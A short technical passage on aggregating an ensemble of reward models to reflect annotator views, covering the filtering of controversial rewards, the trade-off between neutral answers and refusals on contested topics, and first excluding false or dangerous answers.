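Halpern and colleagues remove rewards that disagree with annotators unusually often. In a perfectly calibrated ensemble, rewards that disagree more than five times as often as the least controversial reward possible can have at most a quarter of the weight, so removing them has a limited effect on calibration. But because this method detects unpopular views rather than dangerous ones, it could remove a harmless minority's reward and keep one that favours a popular falsehood. For some contested topics, the researchers recommend a neutral answer or a refusal instead of a calibrated mixture, but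 they warn that refusing too often makes a model less useful and that apparently neutral answers can still be biased.

A developer can instead exclude false and dangerous answers first, then use any of these rules to divide the probability among the rest. This works well for questions about drug doses, where evidence outside the comparisons identifies the wrong answers. It is much harder for moral and political questions, where people who disagree about the best answer often also disagree about which answers are harmful.
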